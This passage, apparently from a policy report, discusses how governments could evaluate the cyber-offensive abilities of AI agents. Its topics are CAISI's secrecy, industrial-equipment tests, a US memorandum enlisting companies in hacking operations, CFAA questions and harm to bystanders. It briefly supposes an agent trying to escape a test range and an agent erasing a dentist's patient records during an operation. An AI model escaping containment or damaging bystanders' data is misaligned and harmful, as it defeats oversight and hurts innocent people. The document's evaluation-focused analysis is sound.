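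The order cannot have stopped every publication, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out afterwards. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models, or the halt may have taken full effect only later. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

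CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 24 November it asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). So it was still sharing methods, even if its results stayed private.

AISI has been more open. It has published the scores, costs and main weaknesses of its tests on Zero Energy, a range the NCSC helped review. This suggests a government can work with an intelligence agency and still publish useful results.

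### Industrial equipment

Government laboratories own equipment that few private evaluators can afford to break. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by remotely opening and closing its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. An AI agent could attempt a similar attack there without endangering anyone's electricity supply. This would test whether an attack causes physical damage much more directly than a simulation such as AISI's Cooling Tower.

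CAISI leads a task force on the national-security risks of AI that includes the Department of Energy, which owns the national laboratories. In January 2026 Anthropic described a project with one of these, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which Claude reconstructed a known attack on a simulated water-treatment plant in about three hours. The laboratory estimated that people would have needed weeks. The project imitated a known attack, mainly to help defenders, so it is weaker evidence of whether a model could devise a new one. No public report appears to describe an agent attacking physical equipment on the scale of the Idaho generator.

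Anti-hacking law does little to stop private evaluators from running this kind of test, because they could lawfully buy a generator and wreck it. The government's advantage is mainly money, space and engineers who know how to do it safely.

### Private companies in government operations

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering a programme in which vetted American companies would help hack foreign criminal groups. The operations could secretly collect information or disrupt the groups' systems. ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet* explains that the memorandum does not itself authorize any operation. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They had until about 11 October to write the programme's procedures, which they are not required to publish.

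The text is unclear about who would do the hacking. In one passage the companies conduct the operations, but the clause on approvals refers to operations by the two departments' own staff. Lawyers at Wiley Rein, an American law firm, treated the question as unresolved. If only officials enter the foreign systems, the CFAA exemption fits fairly well and the companies face little risk. But if company employees do so, the exemption covers them only if a court accepts that their work counts as the activity of a law enforcement agency.

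No court has ruled on whether the exemption protects contractors. There is a reasonable argument that it does, since the companies would act under federal direction with written approval, and the statute does not limit an agency's activity to its employees. But the programme's definition of surveillance includes entering systems without authorization, and the memorandum requires companies to obey the CFAA, a criminal statute that a president cannot waive by memorandum. In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) had already warned in May that companies lack the legal powers and immunities of government agents.

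Congress could settle the matter. A bill introduced in July would let the president issue letters of marque, the licences governments once gave privateers, for operations against foreign cyber threats. Neither chamber had passed it when ComplexDiscovery wrote about the memorandum.

### Could the programme support an evaluation?

If a company used an AI agent in an approved operation and kept complete logs, the logs would show how the agent performed against real opponents who did not expect it, including how long it stayed hidden and whether it kept control of captured servers. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that nothing in the memorandum excludes AI agents.

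Testing models this way would probably be lawful only as a by-product of a genuine operation. The operation must target a foreign criminal group, and the CFAA exemption covers investigation, protection and intelligence. If the directors approved an operation mainly to compare two models, a defendant or a victim could argue that it was research, which falls outside the exemption. Using the logs of a genuine operation to improve an evaluation would be much easier to defend.

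The targets would also be unusual. A criminal's server has different software and defences from a logistics firm's dispatch system, so success against one is weak evidence of success against the other. The programme would not cover an attack on the logistics firm or the dentist in the earlier example, because neither is a criminal group.

Just Security recommends testing agents on realistic, secure cyber ranges before anyone uses them in these operations, then monitoring them in real time and keeping tamper-proof logs. The programme would then depend on ordinary evaluations rather than replace them. Those evaluations could show, for example, that an agent had tried to escape from a range, which would make it a poor choice for an operation in which a mistake could harm a foreign government.

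### Where governments have the greatest advantage

A government's legal power to hack strangers is probably less useful to an evaluator than its other resources. A government owns large, old and complicated networks, and it can consent to an attack on most of them as easily as a company can consent to an attack on its own. It could test an agent on a ministry's live network for three months without warning the ministry's security staff. HSF Kramer cites a Reuters headline from June that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems, which suggests that the US government has already used a model to search its own networks.

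Intelligence agencies also know things about attackers that security companies rarely do. An agency with secret access to a criminal group's servers could count the failed attacks that public cases leave out. If it saw 2,000 attempts and 60 successes, for example, it would know that the group succeeded 3% of the time, and at which stages the other attempts failed. Evaluators could use this to decide which stages to test and how hard to make the tests.

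Classified ranges could include malware that other countries have used and copies of defence networks, neither of which private evaluators can get. An agent might do much worse on such a range than on a public one, or much better if the defence networks are poorly maintained.

### Secret results and offensive uses

The public gets limited use from these resources if the results stay secret. A hospital cannot strengthen its defences against an ability it has not heard of, and outside researchers cannot find errors in tests they have not seen. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed report could show criminals how to attack a power station. But a government can publish a model's scores, the test conditions and the stages the test covered without revealing the attack methods.

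The state's interest in hacking is a harder problem. The NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers, and Just Security cites reports that the NSA was also preparing to use Mythos in offensive operations. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI models and other technology on classified systems. Officials who attack foreign networks are well placed to judge what a model can do, but they may also want to keep an unknown flaw for their own use instead of reporting it to the software's maker, or to keep a powerful model available to their agency.

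Separating the roles would reduce this conflict. A civilian body could publish general findings while the NSA handles those that reveal methods, which is close to what Budd asked for. That would work only if the civilian body had enough staff and could publish without approval from the officials who plan to use the model.

### Foreign law and bystanders

Approval from one government does not make an attack lawful in another country. A British warrant, for example, would not make an attack lawful in Brazil. Similarly, if an American company in the programme broke into a server in Leeds, the CMA would still apply. Section 10 would not help the company, because that section preserves only powers under British legislation. The company's employees could face arrest when they travelled, even if the Justice Department had approved every step.

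Even a lawful target can be on an innocent person's machine. Raghavan and colleagues note that attackers routinely send their traffic through hijacked servers, cloud services and personal devices. If the criminals who attacked the logistics firm were still using the dentist's computer as a relay, an operation against their infrastructure could reach that computer. An agent told to disable the relay might also erase the patients' records.

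Companies in the American programme must stop and report any activity beyond what the directors approved, including an accidental attack on a system in the United States. They may not carry out operations likely to cause death or serious injury. Neither rule would necessarily protect the dentist, because he is abroad and the relay might be on the approved list because criminals were using it. He would probably learn of the operation only when his computer stopped working.
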